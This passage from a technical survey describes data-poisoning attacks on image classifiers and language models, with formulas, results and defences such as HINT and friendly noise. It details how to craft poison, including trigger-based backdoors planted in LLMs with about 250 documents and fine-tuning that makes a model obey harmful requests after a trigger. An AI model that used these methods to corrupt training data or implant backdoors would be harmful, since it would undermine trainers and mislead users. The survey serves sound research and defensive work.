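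Low mutual information could also result from a shortcut. A network that responds to the noise instead of the object will produce features for the poisoned image that reveal little about the clean one. Zhu, Miao and colleagues have some evidence that low mutual information plays a causal role. When they added a penalty on mutual information to error-minimising noise, clean accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%. However, the penalty may have produced a better shortcut.

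This doubt also applies to their new method, which makes the features of poisoned images in the same class as similar as possible and keeps different classes apart. Tighter clusters lower $H(Z')$. In their argument, they treat $H(Z'\mid Z)$ as constant, although a new kind of noise can change it. One would also want a shortcut to form tight, separate clusters.

The method works well, whatever the explanation. It reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 1.17% on CIFAR-100, and it still reduced accuracy to 10.49% on CIFAR-10 when changes were limited to 4 levels. It also lowered a two-layer network's accuracy from 56.15% to 17.82%, whereas adversarial examples lowered it only to 55.78%. JPEG compression, a defence covered in a later section, undoes most of the effect.

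### What poisoned networks still learn

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested whether poisoned networks learn anything about the objects in the images. They trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, froze all but its last layer, and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images. Features from a network with random weights gave 35.97% accuracy. The best features learned from adversarial examples gave 69.99%, those from autoregressive noise 58.73%, and those from the neural tangent attack 57.12%. Error-minimising noise gave 39.56%, and the version of it that uses one pattern per class gave 34.09%, less than random weights.

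These results show that adversarial examples leave the network with useful features attached to the wrong labels, as the relabelling experiments by Fowl and colleagues suggested. Error-minimising noise instead prevents the network from learning most of the useful features, as the shortcut account predicts. With autoregressive noise, the network learns useful features in the first passes through the data and loses them later.

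Even if the "protected" pictures still teach a network something, which might worry a data owner, the practical gain for the trainer is doubtful. In Fowl and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-18 trained on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10, also 5,000 images, reached 82.30% accuracy. A trainer with that many clean images would do better to train on them directly than to repair a poisoned network.

### Pretrained networks

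A network that already has useful features relies much less on shortcuts. Suppose the model in the two-number example starts with $w_1=3$ and $w_2=0$. It already gives correct labels a probability of 95%, so the first step adds only 0.24 to the weight on the pattern, compared with 2.5 for a model that starts from zero. Even if training continues until the typical score is again 13, clean accuracy stays at about 96%.

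Li and colleagues found the same tendency in real networks. They fine-tuned all layers of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on poisoned images. In the table, "Synthetic noise" is Yu and colleagues' method, and BAIT is Li and colleagues' method, described in the previous section.

| Data set | Unaltered | Error-minimising noise | Synthetic noise | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.10% | 61.82% | 54.20% | 14.40% |
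| CIFAR-100 | 55.73% | 55.53% | 36.98% | 20.77% |
| SVHN | 90.96% | 37.55% | 38.91% | 14.37% |

On CIFAR-100, error-minimising noise made almost no difference. Training on the noise changed the pretrained weights about as much as training on clean images, and accuracy on clean test images rose together with accuracy on the training set, so the network was evidently learning about the objects. Giving the poisoner a pretrained surrogate helped only a little on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was still 59.84%.

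BAIT did much better than five older methods because its patterns are strong enough to override the object in the picture. Even when its noise was computed on CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy on Flowers102, a collection of flower photographs, to 24.91%, while the older methods left it between 44% and 48%.

Frozen early layers are a further obstacle because they filter out much of the fine-grained noise. Wang, Ni and colleagues therefore train their surrogate with an added penalty that keeps the statistics of its early features close to those of a pretrained network on clean images. Noise computed on this surrogate resembles natural texture and passes through the frozen layers more easily. In tests on an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 with its first layers frozen, clean accuracy was 32.96% on CIFAR-10 (compared with 65.19% for error-minimising noise), 24.39% on CIFAR-100 (64.27%) and 31.56% on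 Tiny-ImageNet (57.18%).

That is a clear improvement, but a model with 33% accuracy on ten classes has still learned something. When Wang, Ni and colleagues pretrained the network so that its early layers responded more strongly to objects, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to between 45% and 55%. They did not test BAIT with frozen layers, so it is unclear which method an owner should prefer if they don't know how the trainer will proceed.

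### Adding colour shifts

Wang, Zhang and colleagues combine two perturbations. The first is a class-targeted adversarial perturbation of at most 8 levels, computed on five surrogate models at once. The second is a slight tint, a fixed change to the red, green and blue values of every image in a class. A ResNet-18 trained on images with both perturbations had an accuracy of 13.26% on CIFAR-10 and 6.78% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

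The tint is meant to survive treatments that remove fine-grained noise. In one comparison, JPEG compression restored accuracy to 80.65% without the tint but only to 31.18% with it. Accuracy averaged 23.29% across training with no defence and with each of seven defences, against 39.58% for the best of twelve older methods. The comparison is not quite equal, because the 8-level limit does not apply to the tint, which the poisoner limits only by measures of how similar the image looks to the original.

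### Beyond image classification

Most of this work still concerns classifiers, but Li and colleagues list versions of unlearnable examples for image segmentation, three-dimensional point clouds and diffusion models, which generate images. Wang, Ni and colleagues describe a version for models that learn from pictures and captions together. The data's owner jointly optimises noise in the picture and trigger words in the caption.

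Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested their own noise on a model that matches pictures with captions, using Flickr8K, a set of captioned photographs. When the model searched for a picture's caption, the share of searches with the right caption in the first ten results fell from 22.7% to 13.9%. When it searched for a caption's picture, the equivalent share fell from 18.5% to 16.7%. These losses are much smaller than in classification, where the noise can be tied to a fixed set of labels.

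Zhang and colleagues list five ways owners protect pictures by adding signals that affect machines, including unlearnable examples. The others hinder face recognition, disrupt editing or imitation by generative models, keep automated programs out of websites, and help trace copies. An owner may need several of them, because making a picture useless for training doesn't stop a model from editing it without training on it.

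## Poisoning a small share of the training data

The perturbations in the last two sections work when they cover nearly every training image, and lose most of their effect when a fifth of the data is clean. A stranger who uploads pictures to the web cannot cover that much of the training set, because other people supply most of it. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) point out in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that such a poisoner can only add examples unless he breaks into the trainer's database. Even if he adds as many examples as the trainer already had, half of the data is still clean.

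### Why the clean majority protects the model

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove a result that shows how strong this protection can be. Suppose the loss is smooth and training on clean data alone leads to the weights $\theta_0$. If a small share $p$ of the data is poison, the weights move by about

$$\theta_p-\theta_0\approx -p\,H^{-1}g,$$

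where $H$ holds the second derivatives of the clean loss and $g$ is the average gradient of the poison at $\theta_0$. The clean loss is at its minimum there, so a small move in any direction raises it only slightly. If the test loss has the same shape as the clean training loss, it rises by about

$$\tfrac12\,p^2\,g^{\top}H^{-1}g .$$

A poisoner who controls 1% of the training data does about a hundredth of the damage he would do with 10%. To make up for a small share, he needs examples with very large gradients, which ordinary-looking examples seldom have.

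### Back-gradient optimisation

*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to compute poison for a deep network by tracing each point's effect through the training of all the network's layers. The attack adds one point $x_c$ at a time, with a fixed wrong label, and needs the gradient of the validation loss with respect to that point. The exact formula for simple models requires inverting $H$. Back-gradient optimisation avoids this by running a shortened training process forwards and then backwards.

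1. Train the model for a limited number of steps, between 60 and 200 in most of the experiments, on the clean data plus $x_c$. Keep only the final weights.
2. Compute the slope of the validation loss with respect to those weights and call it $v$. Set $u=0$.
3. Go back through training one step at a time, updating
$$u\leftarrow u-\eta\,\frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{train}}}{\partial x_c\,\partial\theta}\,v,\qquad v\leftarrow v-\eta\,Hv,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}.$$
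4. Move $x_c$ a little in the direction of $u$, which raises the validation loss, and start again from step 1 until the loss stops rising.

At each step, $v$ measures how a small change to the current weights would affect the final validation loss, and $u$ adds up the influence of $x_c$ on every training step. The last update undoes a training step, so the computer doesn't have to store all the intermediate weights. With plain gradient descent, it undoes the step only approximately, because it uses the gradient at the later weights instead of the earlier ones.

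The attack worked well on small models with little data. In a spam-filtering test with 100 training emails, poison making up 15% of the data raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30% and that of a neural network with ten hidden neurons to 25%. Adding about 60 poisoned points to 1,000 images of handwritten digits almost doubled the error of logistic regression, a linear classifier.

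Ten poison points among 1,000 training images raised the error of a convolutional network with 450,000 weights only slightly, and not significantly. An attack of the same size on logistic regression raised the error from 2% to 4.3%. Poison computed for the logistic regression had no effect on the network.

Lu and colleagues later ran the back-gradient attack on the full MNIST collection of handwritten digits, using 42,000 training images and poisoned images equal to 3% of that number. The accuracy of a convolutional network fell by about a tenth of a percentage point, and computing the poison took 2,153 hours, or about 90 days. They also found that back-gradient poison does less harm in a larger training set, even when the poisoned share stays the same. Results from a thousand images can therefore make an attack look stronger than it would be on a larger training set.

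### Generating the poison in bulk

The attack that Lu and colleagues proposed in 2022 replaces the separate points with a second network that turns ordinary training images into poison. This generator first learns to reproduce its input, so the poison starts out looking normal. The poisoner then alternates between one update of the generator and 20 training steps of a classifier. The generator's update follows the slope

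$$-\frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{train}}}{\partial x\,\partial\theta}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}},$$

which is the exact formula again, but the algorithm finds $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}$ by successive approximation and never has to write out $H$. The labels stay correct.

With poison equal to 3% of the clean data, this attack lowered the accuracy of the MNIST network by 1.11 points. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.95% to 89.41%, after 162 hours of computation on eight graphics processors. Simply giving the added images wrong labels lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 0.16 points.

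### Cancelling the clean gradient

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, investigated why even their own 2022 attack did so little damage. They compared it with overwriting a trained model's weights directly, without using any data. The poison had moved the MNIST network's weights by 74% of their length and lowered accuracy by 1.11 points. Changing the weights directly by 50%, in a direction chosen to do harm, lowered accuracy by 24.78 points. The poison evidently moved the weights a long way in mostly harmless directions.

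They therefore took the harmful weights as a target, which makes them desired weights in the sense of the return favor algorithm. Let $\theta_{\text{des}}$ be the target, $N$ the number of clean examples and $\bar g$ their average gradient at $\theta_{\text{des}}$. The poisoner adds $k$ examples and chooses their images $x'_j$ to minimise

$$\tfrac12\Big\|\,\bar g+\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_\theta L\big(F(x'_j;\theta_{\text{des}}),y_j\big)\Big\|^2 .$$

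The method is called gradient cancelling. At the bad weights $\theta_{\text{des}}$, the gradient from the clean data alone would move the model away, so the poison has to contribute an equal and opposite gradient. If the two sum to zero, gradient descent that reaches $\theta_{\text{des}}$ stays there. The poisoner starts with copies of random training images, keeps their labels, and adjusts their pixels by gradient descent to bring the sum closer to zero. As in the return favor algorithm, he never simulates the training run.

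For a linear model with a convex loss, a zero gradient means that $\theta_{\text{des}}$ minimises the loss. A deep network has many parameter settings with zero gradient, so only retraining can show whether it ends up near $\theta_{\text{des}}$. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, after Lu and colleagues retrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from scratch. Gradient matching, the third method in the table, aligns the poison's gradient with one that would make the model unlearn the clean data.

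| Method | Poison equal to 3% of clean data | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator network (2022) | 5.54 | 6.28 | 17.21 |
| Gradient matching | 6.01 | 7.62 | 9.80 |
| Gradient cancelling | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |

Overwriting the weights with the target weights caused a drop of 21.69 points, so poison equal to 3% of the clean data caused more than half as large a drop.

### A minimum amount of poison

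Some target weights are out of reach below a certain amount of poison, whatever the added examples look like. Logistic regression with two classes shows why. Let $t=y\,(\theta_{\text{des}}\cdot x)$ be the score of an example under the desired weights, which is positive when they classify it correctly. The scalar product of $\theta_{\text{des}}$ with the example's gradient is

$$-\frac{t}{1+e^{t}} .$$

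This is positive for misclassified examples and can be as large as one likes. For correctly classified examples it is negative, but never below $-0.278$, the value at $t\approx1.28$. The bad weights misclassify most clean examples, whose products are therefore positive, and each poison example can offset at most 0.278. The poisoner needs at least

$$\frac{k}{N}\;\ge\;\frac{\theta_{\text{des}}\cdot\bar g}{0.278}$$

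poison examples per clean one.

If the desired weights give every clean example a score of $-0.5$, the bound is 1.12, which means more poison than clean data. If they give every clean example a score of $-0.01$, they still get every one wrong, but the bound falls to 1.8%. However, the best poison has a score of 1.28, so the poison examples must lie 128 times as far along $\theta_{\text{des}}$ as the clean ones. Least-squares regression has no such minimum number of poison examples, because a single extreme point can move the fitted line anywhere.

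For deep networks, meeting the bound is necessary but not sufficient for reaching the target weights. By the two-class formula, which Lu and colleagues found the better guide in practice, ResNet-18 would need poison equal to 129% of the clean data. By the proven bound for ten classes, it would need about a third of the clean data. At 3%, the poisoner cannot reach the target by either estimate, but getting part of the way there does enough harm.

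Real poisoned images couldn't be 128 times as bright as the clean ones. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poison to the range of the clean data, the drop in accuracy on MNIST with 3% poison shrank from 22.79 points to 11.28 for logistic regression and from 9.55 to 5.87 for the convolutional network. The CIFAR-10 figures in the table presumably come from unclipped poison as well. In Lu and colleagues' frozen-network experiments, gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by 29.54 points with unrestricted images, but by only 2.50 when the images had to resemble real photographs.

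### What changes when most of the data is clean

The condition for gradient cancelling also explains a weakness of the return favor algorithm. If the poisoner alters every training image, no clean gradient remains to cancel, so the altered images only need gradients near zero at the desired weights. Raising their scores achieves this, because a well-classified example contributes little to the gradient.

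The same images are nearly useless when they make up only a small share of the training data. The clean examples still pull the model away from the desired weights, and poison with a gradient near zero can't pull it back. In the logistic example, the most useful poison has a score of 1.28, which gives its label a probability of 78%. A higher score makes the poison fit the desired weights better but weakens its pull toward them. This may partly explain why Chan-Hon-Tong found only a small effect from altering one image in a hundred.

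### Poison reconstructed from a malicious gradient

In the attacks described so far, the poisoner prepares the poison once, before training begins. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2025), Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier let the poisoner prepare new examples at every training step. They start from federated learning, where many participants compute gradients on their own data and send them to a central server. A single dishonest participant can ruin the model by sending an invented gradient. Bouaziz and colleagues asked whether someone who can send only images could also ruin it.

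At each step the poisoner does the following.

1. Take the model's current weights, and use a separate collection of similar images to estimate the gradient that the clean batch will produce.
2. Choose a malicious gradient.
3. Search for images and labels whose own gradient comes as close to it as possible, keeping all pixel values valid.
4. Add these images to the batch.

Step 3 borrows from privacy research, where an eavesdropper reconstructs someone's training images from the gradients they produced. A solution must exist in that case, because real images produced the gradients. In step 3 there may not be an image that produces the desired gradient. An image has 3,072 adjustable values and the network in the main experiments had 1.6 million weights, so most gradients can't be produced by any image.

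Bouaziz and colleagues tried three malicious gradients. The first reverses the average gradient of the batch, so that the model climbs the loss instead of descending. If one example in a hundred is poison, its gradient must be more than 99 times as long as the average clean one and point the opposite way. The second makes the average perpendicular to the clean gradient, which should stall training. The third, known as "Little is Enough", subtracts from each entry of the clean gradient a multiple of that entry's standard deviation across examples:

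$$g_{\text{attack}}=g_{\text{clean}}-z\,\sigma .$$

With 1% poison in each batch, the first two slowed training slightly at most. The third made three of four runs diverge when the trainer used ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and accuracy fell to random guessing. The abstract of the published version calls this the first "worst-case availability attack" on neural networks through data poisoning. Fowl and colleagues had already pushed accuracy below chance, but they altered the whole training set.

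The result depends heavily on the optimizer and the type of network. Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent, rescales each update, so a huge gradient can't move the weights far. Under Adam, the network's best validation accuracy was 67.1% without poison and 66.3% with 1% poison. With 20% poison it still reached 62.1%, but took 22 passes through the data instead of 4, which would be expensive for someone training a large model. Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, also needed much more poison. When the poisoner could send invented gradients directly, 1% was enough to reduce accuracy to 10% under Adam too, so restricting the poisoner to images offers some protection.

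The poisoner also needs to see the current weights and the update rule at every step, though not the clean batch, and to respond before the next step. The poison makes up 1% of each batch, but the images are new every time, so over the planned 50 passes through the data he would supply about half as many different images as there are clean ones. Someone who leaves a few pictures on a website has none of these advantages. The attack also weakened as Bouaziz and colleagues required the poison to look more like real images, and stopping training early limited the damage. They leave open whether the attack would work with a surrogate model in place of the trainer's weights.

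### Poison that passes validation

A poisoner can also try to escape notice by making the model fragile without lowering its accuracy. *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) perturbs training images so that the model does well on ordinary test images but fails when those images change slightly. The attack alters the entire training set, but like small-share attacks, it causes little visible damage.

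The method relies on the curvature of the loss around each image. For a small change $h$ to an image $x$,

$$L(x+h)\approx L(x)+\nabla_x L\cdot h+\tfrac12\,h^{\top}H_x h,$$

where $H_x$ holds the second derivatives with respect to the pixels. Two models can have the same low loss at $x$, and so the same accuracy, but different curvature. Where the slope is near zero, a change of length $r$ in a direction of curvature $\sigma$ raises the loss by $\tfrac12\sigma r^2$. If the curvature is a hundred times larger, a change a tenth as long does the same harm.

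He and colleagues alternate between two steps. They train a surrogate on both the clean and the perturbed images, then adjust the perturbations to minimise

$$L\big(F(x+\delta;\theta),y\big)-\|H_x\|^2,$$

where $\|H_x\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $H_x$. The first term keeps the perturbed images easy to classify and the second increases the curvature around them. Computing $H_x$ takes about 8 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image, so they use the squared length of $H_x v$ for a single unit vector $v$ instead, which takes 0.008 seconds. The formula concerns the surrogate, and the evidence that other networks inherit the curvature is experimental.

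With changes of at most 3 levels per pixel, they measured the following accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Ordinary test images, clean training | Ordinary test images, poisoned training | Noisy test images, clean training | Noisy test images, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 89% | 75% | 80% | 45% |
| ResNet-18 | 81% | 76% | 60% | 41% |
| ResNet-50 | 78% | 73% | 63% | 37% |

The noise is random, so the poisoned models fail even without an adversary at test time, and they do worse against one. On adversarial examples that change each pixel by at most one level, the accuracy of VGG16 was 65% with clean training and 14% with poisoned training.

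The poison is harder to notice in some cases than in others. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, ResNet-18 had 72% accuracy with or without the poison, but the smallest perturbation that changed the network's prediction shrank to about a third of its original size. On CIFAR-10, VGG16's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 14 percentage points, which anyone training the network would notice if they knew what accuracy to expect. Testing with noisy images would reveal the problem in both cases.

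### Number or percentage in language models

Language models train on so much text that even 0.1% of it is more than most poisoners could write. So it matters whether a poisoner needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text.

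Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). The attack was meant to create a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. It failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

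The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned already trained models, using a smaller data set, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. In another test, however, models needed more poisoned examples when these were packed into fewer batches, perhaps because learning the backdoor takes a certain number of separate training steps.

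*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite. The poisoner instructs a language model to love a subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, has it answer ordinary prompts, and removes every answer that mentions the subject. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers adopt the same attitude. The researchers' post about the work, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, reports that 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000.

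The training stage can't explain the disagreement, since Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered in fine-tuning. A reader of the post suggested a better explanation, which is that the attacks had different goals. Suppose that poisoned examples always call for answer B and clean examples always call for answer A. If the poisoned and clean prompts are alike, a model fits the data best by giving B a probability equal to the poisoned share, so adding clean examples makes B less likely. If only the poisoned prompts contain a trigger, the best fit after the trigger is always B, however many clean examples there are. There only have to be enough poisoned examples for the model to learn the trigger.

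Newer results show that the number of poisoned examples alone doesn't determine whether poisoning works, even for triggers. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B could learn to answer Michael in German but respond normally to control prompts. With 100,000 clean examples and batches of 128, the model learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average, which happens above 64,000 total examples.

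Clean data could also help the poisoner. Without clean data, Gemma-3-4b-it needed about 50,000 poisoned examples to learn the backdoor behaviour, which was answering in German. When 2,500 poisoned examples were mixed with 97,500 clean ones, it answered in German 92% of the time in one run. A defender who dilutes suspicious data with clean data might therefore strengthen the backdoor.

Neither Souly and colleagues nor *Phantom Transfer* measured a general loss of accuracy, so the finding that 250 documents are enough doesn't mean that 250 documents could make a language model worse at everything.

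Halder and colleagues come closer to that question. They trained language models on text with a controlled share $p$ of poison, larger than in the backdoor studies, and measured perplexity on clean text, which is higher the worse a model predicts it. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law,

$$\Delta\approx C\,p^{a},$$

so general damage does depend on the share. Both $C$ and $a$ were higher for larger models. The exponent was not a whole number, although the argument for smooth losses at the start of this section predicts exactly 2. Halder and colleagues suspect that rare examples make the difference: a model that gives them more weight learns more from clean text, but also from poison. They prove that this can produce such exponents in a simplified linear model, and offer it as a hypothesis for language models.

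## Defences that add helpful noise or data

A defender who knows exactly how a poison shifts a model can add the reverse shift to the training data, but has little need for this defence. *HINT* (Van, Carey and Wu, 2023) considers a trainer who knows less, and who has scraped most of the training images from untrusted sources but also holds a small validation set that people have checked. The trainer perturbs the scraped images so that a network trained on them does well on the checked ones. This amounts to inverse poisoning with a validation set in place of the test set, though neither *HINT* nor the papers on the other methods described here use that name.

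Let $L_{\text{val}}(\theta)$ be the average loss on the validation set. The trainer picks a set $S$ of training images, leaves the others alone ($\delta_i=0$), and solves

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\beta,\;i\in S}\; L_{\text{val}}(\theta(\delta))\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_\theta\sum_i L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i).$$

The poisoner's problem has the same condition but the opposite aim, which is to maximize the loss on clean images. The images $x_i$ in the trainer's problem may already contain poison, so the trainer adds the helpful noise on top of it. Unlike someone who only publishes data, the trainer also controls the training run and can revise the noise while the network learns.

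### Influence functions

To choose the noise, the trainer has to know how the validation loss responds to each pixel of each training image. Influence functions estimate this without retraining the model. Koh and Liang brought them from statistics to machine learning in 2017.

Suppose the trainer gives one example $(x,y)$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in the average training loss. The best weights then move by about $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(F(x;\theta),y)$, where $H$ holds the second derivatives of the average training loss. The gradient is the example's pull on the weights. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ turns this pull into a movement, which is small in directions where the training loss curves steeply. The slope of the validation loss then gives the effect of that movement, and the product is the example's influence:

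$$I(x,y)=-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(F(x;\theta),y).$$

If $I$ is positive, extra weight on the example raises the validation loss. Deleting one of $N$ examples changes the loss by about $-I/N$.

Differentiating once more, this time with respect to the image, gives one number per pixel:

$$J(x,y)=-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(F(x;\theta),y).$$

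A small increase in a pixel's value changes the validation loss in proportion to that pixel's entry in $J$. Lu and colleagues' poison generator uses this gradient to increase the validation loss, while HINT uses it to reduce the loss.

The two quantities can rank examples differently. Suppose a model is the average of its training numbers and its loss is half the squared distance. If the training numbers average 10 and the trusted numbers average 8, then $I=2(x-10)$ and $J=2$. A training number of 15 has an influence of 10 and a training number of 10 has none, but lowering either by 1 improves the model equally. HINT uses $I$ to decide which images to change and $J$ to decide how to change them, so it may pass over images that would have been just as useful to change.

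### HINT step by step

The name stands for Healthy Influential-Noise based Training. For CIFAR-10, the procedure is as follows.

1. Train the network for a few passes on the data as collected, because influence estimates are unstable at the very start.
2. Compute $I$ for every training example, using 1,000 validation images, and select the half with the largest absolute values.
3. Move each selected image a step against $J$, keeping the total change within 16 levels per pixel: $\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}_\beta(\delta-0.1\,J)$.
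4. Continue training on the changed images together with the unchanged ones.
5. Update the noise again at later points. Van and colleagues did so at passes 5, 15 and 40 of 80.

$H$ is far too large to invert for a whole network. Van and colleagues therefore compute the influence using only the weights of the top layers, and approximate the product $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}$ by repeated random sampling. This product is the same for every training example, so they compute it only once per update.

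### Accuracy with and without HINT

Van and colleagues mixed four kinds of availability poison in equal parts: ordinary adversarial examples, perturbations toward a wrong class, one random pattern per class, and noise from the generator network of *Learning to Confuse*. The poisons could change each pixel by at most 8 levels for CIFAR-10 and 76 for MNIST. The table gives accuracy on 10,000 clean test images.

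| Poisoned share | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, HINT | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, HINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.86% | 93.64% | 98.44% | 98.87% |
| 20% | 92.54% | 92.67% | 97.73% | 98.42% |
| 40% | 91.67% | 92.08% | 97.15% | 98.01% |
| 60% | 83.51% | 91.94% | 96.64% | 96.87% |
| 80% | 80.02% | 91.20% | 95.55% | 95.88% |
| 100% | 48.62% | 90.79% | 74.62% | 88.92% |

HINT makes a large difference only where the poison does a lot of damage. On fully poisoned CIFAR-10, it recovers all but 3 points of the lost accuracy. Training on the 1,000 checked validation images alone could not have achieved this, since a ResNet-18 that Fowl and colleagues trained on 5,000 clean images reached only 82.30%. Van and colleagues did not test the obvious alternative of adding the validation images to the training set.

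The mixture was also a fairly mild test. It left a ResNet-18 with 48.62% accuracy, while a single poison applied to every image can reduce accuracy to below 20%. Van and colleagues also didn't test HINT against a poisoner who knows about it and prepares for it.

The number of images that receive noise has surprisingly little effect on accuracy. With 60% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, accuracy was 92.06% when HINT changed a quarter of the training images and 91.72% when it changed all of them. In the first case, HINT left unchanged poisoned images that made up at least 35% of the training set. This fits the results without a defence, where accuracy drops sharply only once more than 40% of the images are poisoned, so neutralising some of the poison may be enough.

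HINT also worked against targeted poisoning. Van and colleagues ran four targeted attacks five times each, with 490 poisoned images. The attacks succeeded in 19 of the 20 trials without a defence and in 3 with HINT. Test accuracy never fell by more than 0.7 points.

Van and colleagues did not compare HINT with random noise of the same size on the same images, so it is unclear how much of the benefit in any of these results depends on following $J$.

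### How far to trust the influence estimates

That control is worth having because influence estimates can be inaccurate. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the results of retraining. For a tiny network trained on measurements of iris flowers, the rank correlation between the two was 0.97 when training penalised large weights and 0.51 when it did not. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also reduced it considerably. The sampling method that HINT uses to approximate $H^{-1}$ added further error, especially in deeper networks.

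Van and colleagues acknowledge this work and reply that HINT needs only the ranking of the examples, not the exact change in loss. But Basu and colleagues measured rank correlations, so the objection applies to the ranking too. The reply also covers only the choice of images, not the noise, which depends on the sign and size of every entry in $J$.

According to *Delta-Influence*, standard influence estimators still often fail to trace a model's abnormal behaviour back to the poisoned examples that caused it. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the exact influence by differentiating through the entire training run. When they retrained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with random 1% subsets removed, the correlation between its losses and the predictions was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. The method requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and its prediction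 holds for one particular random start and order of examples. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that computing such a gradient takes about as much computation as the training run itself.

Nobody seems to have used exact gradients to compute helpful noise, although this would be the natural next version of HINT. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* used them for an attack, computing poison that lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from about 92% to 78% with 2.5% of the training data corrupted. In the same test, gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by less than 1 point, far less than the 13.73 points that Lu and colleagues had measured for it at a similar share of corrupted data.

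Attackers can also use the approximate gradient. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used it to make an image classifier give a chosen wrong answer for a chosen test image. They altered the 100 most suitable of 45,000 training images and repeated the last of ten training passes. Over 2,000 trials, the share in which the network predicted the chosen class rose from 10% to 37%. The effect faded when they repeated more of the training, because the estimate is accurate only near the weights where they computed it. HINT has the same problem, which is a reason to update the noise during training, but its last update on CIFAR-10 comes halfway through.

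### Friendly noise

A trainer with no checked images at all can still add noise. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, designed their defence for targeted poisoning, where the poisoner wants a wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$ for one test image $x_t$. In the attack called gradient matching, the poisoner perturbs about 1% of the training images until

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_\theta L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i)\approx\nabla_\theta L(F(x_t;\theta),y_{\text{adv}}).$$

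Each training step on the poison then also moves the model toward the wrong answer for $x_t$. A correctly labelled picture does not normally have such a gradient, so the poisoner has to find an unusual spot close to the picture where the loss is high and the gradient changes quickly. Because the gradient changes quickly there, even a small further change to the picture spoils the gradient match.

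The trainer wants to make that change as large as possible without harming ordinary learning. For each image, Liu and colleagues look for the noise

$$\nu_i=\arg\min_{\|\nu\|_\infty\le\zeta}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(F(x_i+\nu;\theta)\,\|\,F(x_i;\theta)\big)-\lambda\|\nu\|_2 .$$

The first term measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change, and the second rewards larger noise. Together they produce strong noise in the parts of the picture to which the network is insensitive and little elsewhere. Liu and colleagues compute the noise once, after five passes through the data. By then the network has rough decision boundaries to preserve, but the poison has not yet taken effect.

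Because this noise leaves the sensitive parts of the image almost untouched, the defence also adds fresh random noise at every training step. Each kind of noise can change a pixel by up to about 16 levels. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Success, no defence | Success, defended | Test accuracy, no defence | Test accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 75% | 0% | 93.50% | 91.52% |
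| MetaPoison | 45% | 20% | 87.61% | 90.82% |
| Sleeper Agent (a backdoor) | 91.72% | 31.20% | 93.36% | 91.31% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 100% | 35% | 92.13% | 79.35% |
| Poison Frogs | 100% | 30% | 92.12% | 79.07% |

(The rise in accuracy under MetaPoison comes from random cropping and flipping, which only the defended run used.)

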